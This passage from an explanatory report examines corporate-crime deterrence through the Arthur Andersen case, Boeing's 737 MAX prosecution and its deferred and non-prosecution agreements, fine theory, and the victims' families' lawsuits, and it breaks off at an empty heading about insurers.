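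The Justice Department (2026) calls 2025 "record-setting" for the Fraud Section. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the section has grown while moving towards health care, consumer and government-programme fraud, which Hinton and Huffman exclude from their main count. In the first six months of President Trump's second term, the department dropped 23,000 criminal investigations, including some into white-collar crime, while greatly increasing immigration prosecutions (Morales and Armstrong, 2026, *Trump's Justice Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration*). The SEC brought 22% fewer actions in its latest fiscal year (Law360, *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*), though the agency says the number of cases is an incomplete measure of its effectiveness.

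Given the shift of staff, a change in priorities is a more likely explanation for the fall in prosecutions than a drop in fraud. If Nguyen's findings still apply, more fraud should follow.

Trump has also pardoned executives whom juries had convicted. One was Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric truck company Nikola. Like Enron, he lied to investors about a business that did not yet work. He shared a video of a truck that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. Milton received a four-year sentence but remained free during his appeal, according to Axios' *Trump pardons a bunch of white-collar crooks* (2025). Two weeks before the pardon, prosecutors had calculated that he owed his victims $695.2 million.

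That figure comes from House Judiciary Democrats (2026), who estimate that Trump's clemency has wiped out a total of nearly $1.7 billion in restitution and fines. In their openly partisan report, they stress that Milton and his wife had given more than $1.8 million to committees supporting Trump's campaign. Trump has portrayed Milton's prosecution as political. Trump also spared David Gentile, who had received seven years for defrauding more than 10,000 investors of $1.6 billion, according to Washington Monthly.

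City AM's *Donald Trump ushers in 2026 with series of white-collar pardons* (2026) reports that Trump had granted clemency to 42 people facing white-collar charges or convictions, and then to 10 more within ten days in January 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump signs 63 pardons and commutations, including for drug charges* (2026) reports that he signed another 63 for various crimes on 3 December. One went to Judith Negron, whom a jury had convicted of helping to run a Medicare fraud. She acknowledged the tension between the administration's campaign against fraud and its pardons of fraudsters, according to Raw Story's *Pardoned fraudster spells out awkward problem with Trump's fraud crackdown* (2026).

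The 52 grants that City AM describes amount to about one for every 80 white-collar prosecutions in a single year, so an ordinary defendant has little reason to expect one. A rich executive with political connections probably has better odds, and is also the kind of person the Enron trials were meant to deter. If such an executive expects a one-in-four chance of a pardon that cancels both prison and restitution, the expected formal penalty falls by a quarter, though the executive would still face arrest, trial and disgrace.

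## Prosecuting companies: Arthur Andersen and Boeing

A company cannot go to prison, so a court can only fine it, supervise it or give it a criminal record. Prosecutors have been wary of seeking convictions against large companies since 2002, when they charged Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and the firm collapsed. Boeing signed a confession in 2021, and prosecutors later concluded that it had broken the accompanying agreement, but it still has not been convicted of deceiving the FAA.

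### Andersen's collapse

In October 2001, as problems in Enron's accounts emerged, Andersen's staff began destroying Enron documents. Nancy Temple, one of the firm's lawyers, had written in her notes that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". She then suggested reminding the Enron team of the firm's document policy, under which staff were to discard papers they did not need to support the audit. David Duncan, who led the Enron account, gave his team the same reminder on 23 October, and they then shredded documents on a large scale. The shredding stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

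Prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen in March 2002 on one count of obstructing justice. Andersen refused to plead guilty because SEC rules bar a convicted firm from auditing public companies. Nine months before the indictment, it had paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, and had accepted a court order against further violations. Andersen was therefore another case of misconduct after exposure, although shredding documents is a different offence from approving false accounts.

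Many clients left after the indictment, and Andersen's foreign partners joined its rivals. A jury convicted the firm in June after ten days of deliberation, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. Andersen had employed about 85,000 people, 28,000 of them in the United States, and most had nothing to do with Enron. The court fined the firm $500,000 and sentenced it to five years' probation.

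In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The law made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade others to destroy documents needed for an official proceeding. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting lawfully. The Court held that a conviction required the persuader to know that the conduct was wrong and to have a particular proceeding in mind. It did not find Andersen innocent, and prosecutors could have tried the firm again, but little of the firm remained. Duncan, who had pleaded guilty and testified against Andersen, later withdrew his plea.

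Andersen might not have survived even without the indictment. Enron had already dismissed it, other clients were leaving, and Enron's investors were suing it. But the indictment made recovery much harder, because a felony charge threatened the licence and the reputation for honesty that an auditor needs.

### Whether a conviction destroys a company

Many prosecutors and defence lawyers concluded from Andersen that charging a large company could ruin thousands of innocent people. In January 2003 the Justice Department issued guidelines that encouraged prosecutors to consider alternatives to charging companies that cooperated. DPAs with companies had been rare, but within a few years prosecutors were making dozens annually. In August 2005, three months after the Supreme Court's ruling, they gave one to KPMG, another of the big accounting firms. KPMG admitted helping wealthy clients evade tax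 and paid $456 million. Convicting KPMG could have left only three firms able to audit most of the world's largest companies.

The fear seems exaggerated for most companies. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none.

This doesn't prove that a conviction is harmless. Prosecutors choose when to seek a conviction, and if they offer deferred prosecution agreements to the most fragile companies, the companies convicted will be those most likely to survive. They also sometimes accept a guilty plea from a subsidiary to protect the parent company. Still, if convictions usually destroyed companies, even careful prosecutors would have destroyed a few by mistake in ten years. Andersen is better evidence about auditors and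 other firms that need a licence to operate than about manufacturers.

A large manufacturer or producer can survive more than one conviction, as the oil company BP did. In 2007 a BP subsidiary agreed to plead guilty over a Texas refinery explosion that had killed 15 people. The plea did not prevent a second disaster in 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP, killed 11 people. BP pleaded guilty over that too. The government barred it from new federal contracts for about 16 months, but BP remained one of the world's largest oil companies.

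### Pleas, DPAs and NPAs

Prosecutors who want to settle with a company have three main options. The most lenient is usually a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), in which they agree not to pursue a charge as long as the company keeps to its terms.

| | Guilty plea | DPA | NPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Filed, and ends in a conviction | Filed, then dropped if the company complies | Usually never filed |
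| Admission | The company admits the crime in court | The company usually admits the facts in writing | The company usually admits the facts in writing |
| Court review | The judge can reject the deal | The judge has very little power over the terms | Usually none |
| Federal contracts | The conviction is a ground for exclusion, but agencies decide | No conviction, but agencies can act on the conduct itself | No conviction, but agencies can act on the conduct itself |

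A defence contractor like Boeing depends on federal contracts, but a conviction does not by itself decide whether it keeps them. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts for 20 months over the stolen Lockheed documents, although Boeing had not been convicted. Agencies can also keep buying from a convicted company if they need its products. The United States has few other suppliers of military aircraft, so Boeing would probably not have lost most of its defence business by pleading guilty.

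Any of these deals may require an independent monitor, an outsider who reports to the authorities on whether the company is keeping its promises. These reports are usually confidential, which makes it hard to judge how well monitors work. A federal judge tried to publish the monitor's report on the bank HSBC, which had signed a DPA in 2012 over money laundering, but an appeals court overruled the judge in 2017.

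### Boeing's 2021 agreement

Boeing's DPA of January 2021 had a three-year term. It required Boeing to run a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. If Boeing complied, prosecutors would drop the charge six months after the term ended. They did not require a monitor, saying that the misconduct had not been widespread, that senior managers had not facilitated it, and that Boeing had already begun to improve.

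The victims' families learned of the deal only after it was done. Federal law gives crime victims a right to confer with prosecutors, and in February 2020 a representative of the Flight 302 families had contacted the department. Officials replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, which was untrue. According to the Fifth Circuit, the department later apologized for what it called an "inadvertent internal miscommunication".

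Prosecutors also believed that the families had no such right, because the crime was deceiving the FAA and the people on board were not its legal victims. Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, rejected that view in October 2022. Paul Cassell, a law professor who represents many of the families without charge, summarizes the judge's reasoning in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026): if Boeing had told the FAA the truth about MCAS, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. O'Connor wrote in 2023 that Boeing's offence might properly be considered the "deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", according to Insurance Journal.

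The ruling did not help the families much. In January 2023 Boeing pleaded not guilty to a charge whose facts it had already admitted. The following month O'Connor found that prosecutors had violated the families' rights through a legal error, not in bad faith, but that he had no power to change the DPA. That December the Fifth Circuit declined to intervene because it was too early. It said the judge would have to consider the public interest and the victims' rights if prosecutors later asked him to dismiss the charge.

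### The breach

On 14 May 2024 the department told O'Connor that Boeing had broken the agreement. The door-plug blowout had happened four months earlier, two days before the DPA's term ended, but the breach concerned Boeing's compliance programme more broadly. The grounds appear in an attachment to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

Boeing had no central compliance department at the time of the fraud, but it appointed its first global chief compliance officer in May 2020. It also introduced rules and compulsory training on how employees communicate with regulators. Prosecutors acknowledged the rules and training as a direct remedy for the conduct they had charged.

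In their view, Boeing hadn't extended its anti-fraud programme to its factories. Before Boeing delivers a MAX to an American airline, one of its employees relies on the factory's records to certify to the FAA that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. If a worker removes a part to fix something behind it and doesn't record the removal, the part may go back incorrectly or not at all, and the employee who signs the certificate has no way of knowing that it is false.

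The danger is greater when work is done out of sequence, because workers often have to remove installed parts to fix an earlier mistake. Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing warned in several internal risk assessments that such work could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft. Senior executives still prioritized moving aircraft through the factory, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The compliance department took no part in these assessments, so nobody considered whether the problem could also lead to false statements to the FAA.

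Failing to guard against fraud is a looser standard than committing it, and the DPA let prosecutors alone decide whether Boeing had breached it. Boeing said at the time that it had honoured the agreement. When it signed the NPA a year later, it accepted only that these findings were the department's view.

The episode is still evidence about specific deterrence. Boeing had a criminal charge pending for three years, and so had a strong reason to satisfy the prosecutors. It improved most in its dealings with regulators, which had led to the charge, and least in manufacturing, where improving meant slowing production.

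### The rejected plea

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge. Under the agreement, it would have served a term of probation, had an independent monitor for three years, and spent at least $455 million on compliance and safety. The Justice Department put that at about 75% more per year than Boeing had planned to spend on compliance in 2024.

Many of the families objected because they wanted a trial, or at least a harsher deal. O'Connor rejected the plea on 5 December 2024 as contrary to the public interest. Most news reports, including OPB (2025), emphasized his concern that diversity policies at Boeing and in the government could make race a factor in choosing the monitor. He also objected that the court would have too small a role in supervising Boeing. A year later, in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas,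 2025) dismissing the case, he wrote that he had also rejected the plea because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor.

A judge can reject a plea deal but can't rewrite it, and the deal that followed was weaker on every point that had troubled Judge O'Connor. Under the plea he rejected, Boeing would have had a felony conviction and three years under a monitor, and it would have answered to a judge if it broke its probation. Prosecutors could instead have taken Boeing to trial, as many of the families hoped. O'Connor set a trial date in June 2025, but by then a new administration was in charge of the Justice Department.

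### The NPA and its critics

On 29 May 2025 the department and Boeing signed an NPA. Boeing again admitted that its conduct was a crime, and it agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion. The agreement lasts two years from the date Boeing hires its consultant, although prosecutors may add a third year or end it early. When it ends, Boeing's chief executive must certify that the company has kept its promises on compliance, and a knowingly false certificate would be a crime. The agreement does not protect any individual from prosecution.

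The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that favours limited government, wrote that a non-prosecution agreement is "as good as it gets" for a corporate target unless prosecutors decline the case. The agreement was unusually good for Boeing, which already faced a charge.

#### The consultant

The plea deal had required a monitor. The NPA instead requires an "independent compliance consultant". Much like a monitor, the consultant will assess Boeing's progress, recommend improvements and report directly to the government. The main difference is that Boeing chooses the consultant.

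The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025) gives two reasons for the change. Boeing's compliance programme had improved since the plea deal, and the FAA had increased its oversight, with full-time inspectors at each major Boeing factory. Only the first can explain why prosecutors changed their minds, because the extra oversight began in January 2024, six months before the plea deal in which they still insisted on a monitor. Department policy had also become less favourable to monitors. The new guidance on their use is dated 12 May 2025, the day negotiations with Boeing produced the outline of the NPA.

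Judge O'Connor found the change hard to accept because prosecutors had argued that Boeing could not reform itself without an outsider, and now they trusted it to choose one itself. His criticism is fair, although Boeing's compliance programme could have improved in those ten months, and he did not examine how much it had.

#### The risk of losing at trial

Prosecutors said a trial might end in an acquittal, leaving Boeing with no further punishment. A jury had acquitted Mark Forkner, and Boeing might also have contested whether it had breached the DPA.

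O'Connor called this "unserious", because the government had a confession, signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer, that covered every element of the crime. Boeing had also agreed that prosecutors alone would decide whether it had broken the DPA. O'Connor thought Forkner's defence had been to blame Boeing's corporate culture, which the charge against Boeing targeted.

The confession is a strong argument, but the distinction between the cases is less convincing. The charge against Boeing alleged that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA, and a jury had already acquitted one of them. Because a company can commit this crime only through its people, the acquittal would have been a serious problem for prosecutors if Boeing had not confessed. Given the confession, they would probably have won, but they could reasonably prefer a guaranteed $1.1 billion to the risk of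 a trial.

#### What the families wanted

The families were divided over the agreement. The department reported that relatives of more than 110 of the 346 victims supported it, wanted some kind of settlement before trial, or did not oppose this one. One relative wrote that "the grief resurfaces every time this case is discussed". A lawyer for the families of 49 victims reported that 47 of those families gave "reluctant approval" because the deal offered finality, certainty and some compensation without more litigation.

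Nearly 100 families opposed dismissing the conspiracy charge (Yamat and Stengle, *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge*, 2025). Catherine Berthet, whose daughter died in Ethiopia, asked the judge not to let Boeing "buy its freedom". Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife and three children, said that closing the case this way "weakens deterrence" (Cassell, *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

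The counts are hard to compare because one counts victims and the other counts families, and neither includes everyone. The larger figure for consent also combines people who supported the deal with people who did not oppose it. At the appeal, Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families had "affirmatively supported" the deal, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*.

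The opponents argued that the compensation let Boeing buy its way out of a conviction, and one term of the agreement gives this argument some support. Boeing had to deposit $444.5 million for the families within five business days of signing, but nobody could receive any of it until a court had dismissed the charge. A family that needed the money therefore had a reason to want the dismissal, whatever it thought of Boeing. But many of the families who chose the settlement had good reasons to, since accepting the money did not stop them from suing Boeing, and a criminal trial would have delayed compensation, perhaps for years.

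#### A deal that did not wait for the judge

Because Boeing already faced a charge, prosecutors needed the court's permission to drop it. But they signed the non-prosecution agreement before asking, and agreed not to prosecute Boeing even if Judge O'Connor refused. The families' lawyers called this an "extraordinary provision" in a motion quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Peter Reilly on the Cash For Immunity Boeing Non Prosecution Agreement*. If the judge had refused, the charge would have remained, with no prosecutor free to bring it to trial. The families asked him to appoint a special prosecutor, but he declined.

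They also argued that the agreement was unenforceable because the legal deadline for prosecuting the fraud had passed, so Boeing could break its promises without fear of a new charge. The department had tried to prevent this through the NPA, which allows it to prosecute Boeing, until a year after the agreement ends, for anything that was within the deadline when Boeing signed. The Fifth Circuit later agreed with the department that this provision covers the original charge, which had been pending since 2021.

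### The dismissal

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He agreed with the families that the NPA failed to secure the accountability needed for "the safety of the flying public", but concluded that the law gave him no choice.

Under a federal rule, prosecutors may drop a charge only "by leave of court". Earlier Fifth Circuit decisions allow a judge to refuse if the dismissal is "clearly contrary to manifest public interest", but they define this power narrowly. A judge must presume that prosecutors are acting in good faith, and may refuse only if they have betrayed the public interest or failed to give real reasons. The examples of betrayal include taking a bribe, disliking the victim and dropping a case to attend a social event, but not making a bad deal.

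The families, by contrast, read the phrase to mean that a judge who finds the government's reasons unsupported can decide the public interest for himself. According to The Texas Lawbook, the department replied that the families were asking the court to replace the prosecutors' judgment on trial risk with its own, and that no appeals court had ever upheld a refusal on such grounds. O'Connor sided with the department. One case he relied on was a Fifth Circuit decision reversing a trial judge who had refused to let prosecutors drop serious charges in return for a plea to a lesser one.

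The rule makes sense because a judge who could force prosecutors to continue would be acting as both prosecutor and judge, and most defendants would be worse off. But its main purpose is to protect defendants from prosecutors who drop a charge and then bring it again, so it works poorly when prosecutors and a powerful defendant agree and the victims object.

O'Connor also found that the department had respected the families' rights this time. It had met with them in December 2024 and May 2025 and considered their written comments. A lawyer for more than 60 families told him the consultation had been reasonable.

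### The appeals

The families asked the Fifth Circuit to overturn both agreements. Boeing (2025) argued that the families had had "extraordinary involvement" in the case, and that the law on victims' rights does not allow victims to appeal against a dismissal as such. On 31 March 2026, a three-judge panel ruled against the families on every point.

The panel held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. An agreement not to prosecute is a kind of contract, and Boeing's breach had released the department from it. The panel found no violation in how prosecutors handled the 2025 agreement, because they had discussed it with the families by video call and had never promised to wait for the judge before signing. It also held that it lacked jurisdiction to review whether dropping the charge served the public interest.

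Cassell called the ruling a "bait-and-switch". The same court had said in 2023 that the families' challenge was premature, then said in 2026 that it was too late. Although each ruling makes sense alone, together they left the families without a remedy for the violation O'Connor had found, and Boeing's breach of the agreement ended their challenge to it. In asking the full court to reconsider, the families called this a "mootness" loophole that lets corporate defendants game the courts (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

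Cassell's complaint about the order of events is weaker. He says this was the first time prosecutors had signed a binding agreement not to prosecute before asking a court to dismiss the case. The Fifth Circuit pointed to two earlier cases in which the promise came first, but in one of them prosecutors made it before filing any charge, so they did not need a judge's permission.

The court asked the government to respond to the request for a rehearing and delayed putting its ruling into effect. On 22 May 2026 it denied the request and issued an amended opinion with the same result. The ruling took effect on 18 June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's public record of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

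The families do not appear to have petitioned the Supreme Court. The usual deadline was 20 August 2026, 90 days after the Fifth Circuit's refusal. The department's record, updated on 24 July, lists no petition. Cassell wrote publicly about earlier stages of the case, but his author page, Reason's *Paul Cassell*, has no later post about a petition.

### Companies that settle more than once

Boeing's breach of its deferred prosecution agreement doubled its criminal fine but did not lead to a conviction. Such an agreement relies on the threat of prosecution if the company fails to comply, so other companies might conclude from this case that prosecutors won't carry out the threat.

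Two other cases suggest it isn't always. The Swiss bank UBS signed an NPA in 2012 over the manipulation of interest rates. In 2015 prosecutors declared that it had broken the agreement, and it pleaded guilty. The Swedish telecoms company Ericsson signed a DPA over bribery in 2019, failed to disclose all it knew, and pleaded guilty in 2023. Both companies survived. Boeing had also agreed to plead guilty, and would have a conviction today if the judge had accepted the deal or the next administration had insisted on one.

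Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said in October 2021 that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. Boeing is one of these companies, since it had paid a criminal penalty in its 2006 settlement.

Monaco's figure is the share of settling companies that had settled before, not the share of past settlers that reoffend. Suppose that 200 companies have settled in the past and 3,400 similar companies have not. If 40 companies settle this year and 6 of them (15%) are repeat offenders, then 3% of the earlier group settled again, compared with 1% of the rest who settled for the first time. In this invented example, a company that had settled before would be three times as likely to settle this year as one that had not.

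Even that would not show that settlements fail to deter. A bank with 200,000 employees has many more people who might break the law than a company with 2,000, and regulators watch it more closely. It would tend to settle more often whether or not its first settlement had any effect. A better test would compare similar companies that resolved similar conduct through a plea, a DPA or an NPA. But this comparison could also mislead, because prosecutors choose the type of deal partly by how likely they think a company is to reform.

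### Current policy

In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division made its policy more generous to companies that report themselves. If a company voluntarily discloses an offence, cooperates fully and corrects the problem, prosecutors will decline to charge it unless there are aggravating circumstances, such as a criminal settlement for similar misconduct within the past five years. Boeing's 2006 agreement would not have counted against it in 2021 under this rule, because it was too old and concerned a different kind of offence. A company that reports itself but narrowly misses the conditions can generally expect a non-prosecution agreement shorter than three years, a large discount on its fine and no monitor. In March 2026 the department adopted a similar policy for all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust.

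Under the guidance on monitors, prosecutors should weigh a monitor's expected benefit against the cost to the company. They must consider how good the company's compliance programme already is and whether a regulator is watching the company. Both considerations helped Boeing, but the second is awkward in a case like the MAX, because the FAA was overseeing Boeing during the fraud and was the agency Boeing deceived.

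Rewarding disclosure could improve deterrence by raising the chance of detection, which matters more than the severity of punishment. But the reward works only if companies already have reason to fear being caught, because a company that discloses must normally give up its profit from the offence. In the earlier example of Becker's model, a company gained 10 from an offence and expected to lose 6. It would have to give up the 10 if it confessed, so it would do better to keep quiet. If the chance of detection doubled, it would expect to lose 12 by keeping quiet and would do better to confess. Having fewer investigators therefore makes the policy less effective, even if its terms are generous.

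## Fines, damages and lost reputation

Boeing's two settlements with the Justice Department came to about $3.7 billion on paper, but only $487 million of that was a fine. The rest was compensation for airlines and families, and money that Boeing had to spend on its own compliance and safety. The 20-month grounding of the MAX cost Boeing far more than the settlements. Enron's investors recovered $7.2 billion, mostly from banks, because Enron had nothing left to pay them.

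### How large a fine should be

Becker's model also shows how large a fine has to be. Suppose an offence does harm h, and the company has a chance p of having to pay a fine f. It expects to pay p × f. For the company to take full account of the harm, the expected fine must equal the harm:

p × f = h, so f = h / p

Suppose a company can save $20 million by skipping safety tests, skipping them does $30 million of harm to other people, and regulators catch one such company in four. If the fine equals the harm, the company expects to pay $7.5 million and comes out $12.5 million ahead. If the fine is instead the harm divided by the chance of being caught, it is $120 million. The company then expects to pay $30 million, $10 million more than it saves.

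Under this rule, a company that could save $40 million would still skip the tests. Economists accept that result for activities such as running a polluting factory, where the benefit can exceed the harm. It makes little sense for fraud, because the gain is usually taken from someone else. To deter fraud, the fine must also exceed the gain divided by p.

A fine is only part of what an offender loses. If the company in the example also paid $30 million in damages and lost $40 million of business, a $50 million fine would bring its total loss to $120 million. A small fine can therefore be enough to deter an offence if the other losses are large and as likely as the fine to follow it.

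### The deterrence trap

In 1981 the legal scholar John Coffee pointed out that the fine needed to deter a crime may be more than a company can pay, a problem he called the deterrence trap. Suppose a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8% risk of getting caught. The fine would have to be at least $12.5 million, but the company has only $10 million to lose. If the risk is below 10%, no fine can deter this company.

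Even an affordable fine hurts people who had no part in the crime, including shareholders and often employees and customers. This makes judges and prosecutors reluctant to impose very large fines. Coffee proposed making the company issue new shares to a fund for crime victims. That would reduce the value of existing shares, including those managers own, without taking cash the company needs for wages and investment.

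Enron is an extreme case of the trap. The company was bankrupt by the time prosecutors had established the fraud, so a fine would have left less money for its creditors.

The trap is less of an excuse in Boeing's case. US law caps the fine for a crime like Boeing's at twice the offender's gain or twice the victims' loss, and prosecutors used the gain. In a letter to the families, the Justice Department (2024) said it would have to prove either amount beyond reasonable doubt. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, had asked for $24.8 billion, based on the losses, and proposed suspending much of it if Boeing spent the money on a monitor and on safety. The full fine was about twice the cash Boeing held, but investors bought about $24 billion of new Boeing shares and similar securities in October 2024. A fine that large would have hurt shareholders badly, but it might not have destroyed the company.

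### What Boeing paid

| Payment | Amount | Who paid | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty, 2021 | $243.6 million | Boeing | US Treasury |
| Airline compensation, 2021 | $1.77 billion | Boeing, less what it had already paid | Airlines |
| Families' fund, 2021 | $500 million | Boeing | Victims' families |
| Shareholder settlement, 2021 | $237.5 million | Directors' insurers | Boeing |
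| FAA fines, 2021 | $23.6 million | Boeing | US government |
| SEC penalty, 2022 | $200 million | Boeing | Investors |
| Criminal penalty, 2025 | $243.6 million | Boeing | US Treasury |
| Families' fund, 2025 | $444.5 million | Boeing | Victims' families |
| Compliance, quality and safety spending, from July 2024 | At least $455 million | Boeing | Boeing's own programmes |
| FAA fine, 2026 | $3.1 million | Boeing | US government |

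Two of these figures overstate what the settlements cost Boeing. Under the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of 2021, Boeing could subtract whatever it had already paid airlines for the grounding. In mid-2019, it had recorded a $5.6 billion charge for compensating airlines, according to *Boeing recovered $500mn from insurers due to fleet suspension* (Sheehan, 2019). When it reached the $2.5 billion settlement, Boeing announced a new charge of only $743.6 million, the sum of the criminal penalty and the families' fund.

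Boeing would also have spent part of the second settlement's compliance money anyway. The Justice Department had estimated that the same $455 million, spread over three years, was about 75% more than Boeing's planned rate of spending. On that estimate, only about $195 million was extra. The department also let Boeing count spending from July 2024 onward, ten months before the two sides signed.

American Machinist's *Boeing Reaches First Settlement with 737 MAX Victims* (2021) reported a shareholder settlement alongside the first deal with the victims' families. Shareholders had sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf for neglecting safety, so the money went to Boeing. The directors' insurers paid it, so the settlement cost the directors nothing.

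### A penalty equal to the savings

Prosecutors based the 2021 penalty on what Boeing had saved by deceiving the FAA. According to the agreement, $243.6 million was Boeing's own estimate of what full simulator training for the MAX would have cost it. Federal sentencing guidelines multiply this figure according to a "culpability score". Boeing's score of 5 meant a multiplier between 1 and 2. The company gained two points for its size and the involvement of an employee with substantial authority. It lost two for cooperating and accepting responsibility, although its response had "frustrated" the investigation for the first six months.

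The score did not depend on how likely Boeing had been to get caught. Prosecutors added no points for Boeing's record, although the agreement mentions the 2006 and 2015 settlements and a 1989 conviction over an employee who illegally obtained confidential military planning documents. They chose the lowest multiplier, 1, so the penalty only equaled Boeing's savings.

A penalty equal to the offender's gain can at best make the offender break even. Boeing's first penalty, $243.6 million, matched its savings. If Boeing had seen a 50% chance of discovery, it would have expected to pay $121.8 million and keep the other half of the savings. The second penalty brought the total to $487.2 million, the legal maximum for that gain. If Boeing had faced no other losses from discovery, that total would have deterred it only if the chance of discovery was above 50%.

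Discovery had other costs, but most came from the crashes. Without a crash, investigators would probably never have read Mark Forkner's messages, and Boeing would have kept all the savings. The two crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, and the 2021 penalty added only about 1% to that. A manager who thought a crash very unlikely had little reason to fear the losses or the penalty. To deter the deception, the FAA would have needed a good chance of discovering it before anyone died.

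### Small fines for rushed work

Boeing's fines from the FAA were much smaller. In January 2026 it paid $3.1 million for violations, some connected with the door-plug blowout, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Boeing's revenue in 2025 was about $89 billion, or $3.1 million every 18 minutes. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led an investigation of Boeing, said such fines are "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business".

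To deter an offence, though, a fine has to outweigh the gain from it, so revenue is a poor measure of whether a fine is large enough. Suppose an airline owes Boeing $30 million on delivery of an aircraft, and Boeing's cost of capital is 6% a year. Delivering a month late then costs Boeing $150,000. A $3.1 million fine for rushing that delivery would be about 20 times the gain, and would deter Boeing if the chance of detection was above about 5%.

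But the $3.1 million covered far more than one delivery. The FAA had found hundreds of violations over six months at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and at its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. If there were 300, the fine came to about $10,000 for each. Many of them probably saved Boeing very little, but a fine of that size would not deter an offence worth $150,000, even if the FAA caught every case. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority, so the law partly limited the fine.

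In one of these violations, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to approve a MAX that the colleague thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. Boeing had already paid about $1.2 million to settle two similar cases under the FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022). The $17 million fine in 2021, partly over unapproved sensors, was nominally $27.2 million, but the FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021) deferred the rest.

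### The families' lawsuits

Boeing settled most of the families' lawsuits confidentially. In November 2021 it reached an agreement with all but two of the families who had lost someone on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Boeing accepted sole responsibility for the crash and did not blame the pilots. It also agreed not to try to move the cases to the families' home countries, where damages would have been far lower, according to AviationPros' *Boeing accepts sole responsibility for 737 MAX crashes*.

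In return, the families gave up any claim to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. They also had to stop gathering evidence about who was at fault. The *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2021) limited any trial with these families to compensation and dismissed their claims against two of Boeing's suppliers.

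The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose great-niece Samya Stumo died in the crash, objected that insurers would pay the compensation, whereas Boeing would have had to pay punitive damages itself. This is a good argument about deterrence, but the families may not have lost much money by giving up punitive damages. Illinois did not allow them in most wrongful-death cases until 2023, and Washington state, where Boeing builds the MAX, allows them only when a statute authorizes them.

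Boeing has used Washington's rule to argue that passengers who sued over the door-plug blowout can't seek punitive damages (Adlin, 2026, *Boeing Says 737 Max Plaintiffs Can't Seek Punitive Damages*). The judge delayed a decision so that the passengers could look for evidence of management's role, Adlin (2026) reported days later in *Boeing 737 Max Judge Delays Ruling On Punitive Damages*.

The end of evidence-gathering may have mattered more, because lawyers for the families could no longer question Boeing's executives under oath about the design of the MAX. Such testimony might have shown what individual managers knew. In March 2025 Judge Jorge Alonso dismissed a family's suit against former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg and his successor, David Calhoun, because the family had not adequately alleged that either man knew of or took part in Boeing's negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's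 *Former Boeing CEOs Dodge Negligence Claims Over 737 Max Crash* (2025).

Three cases had reached a verdict by August 2026, all of them over the Ethiopian crash:

- In November 2025 a jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. Interest raised this to about $35.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Crash Victim’s Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (2025).
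- In May 2026 another jury awarded Stumo's family $49.5 million. This included $21 million for what she suffered on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for the family's grief, as Yamat (2026) reported for the Associated Press.
- In August 2026 a third jury awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, an engineer with the World Food Programme.

A fourth case, due for trial in January 2026, settled shortly after the lawyers had chosen a jury, according to ch-aviation.

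Boeing tried to exclude compensation for the passengers' fear before impact. Judge Alonso refused because a jury could reasonably infer that the passengers knew they were about to die, according to eNCA's *US judge allows potential damages for distress of Boeing MAX victims*. Suffering on the flight accounted for 42% of the Stumo award.

Some families wanted more than money. Ryan's widow sought "accountability and justice from a jury", her lawyer told BSS. But Boeing had already accepted liability, so the juries in the Garg and Stumo cases decided only how much it should pay. Stumo's family had refused to sign the 2021 agreement, and the family's lawyers plan to appeal against the dismissal of claims for punitive damages from executives and suppliers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family of 737 MAX* (2026).

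The three awards total about $107 million before interest, a small sum for Boeing. Large verdicts can have a larger effect by raising what a company must offer to settle other cases, but Boeing had settled nearly all of those before the first jury reached a verdict.

### What the insurers paid

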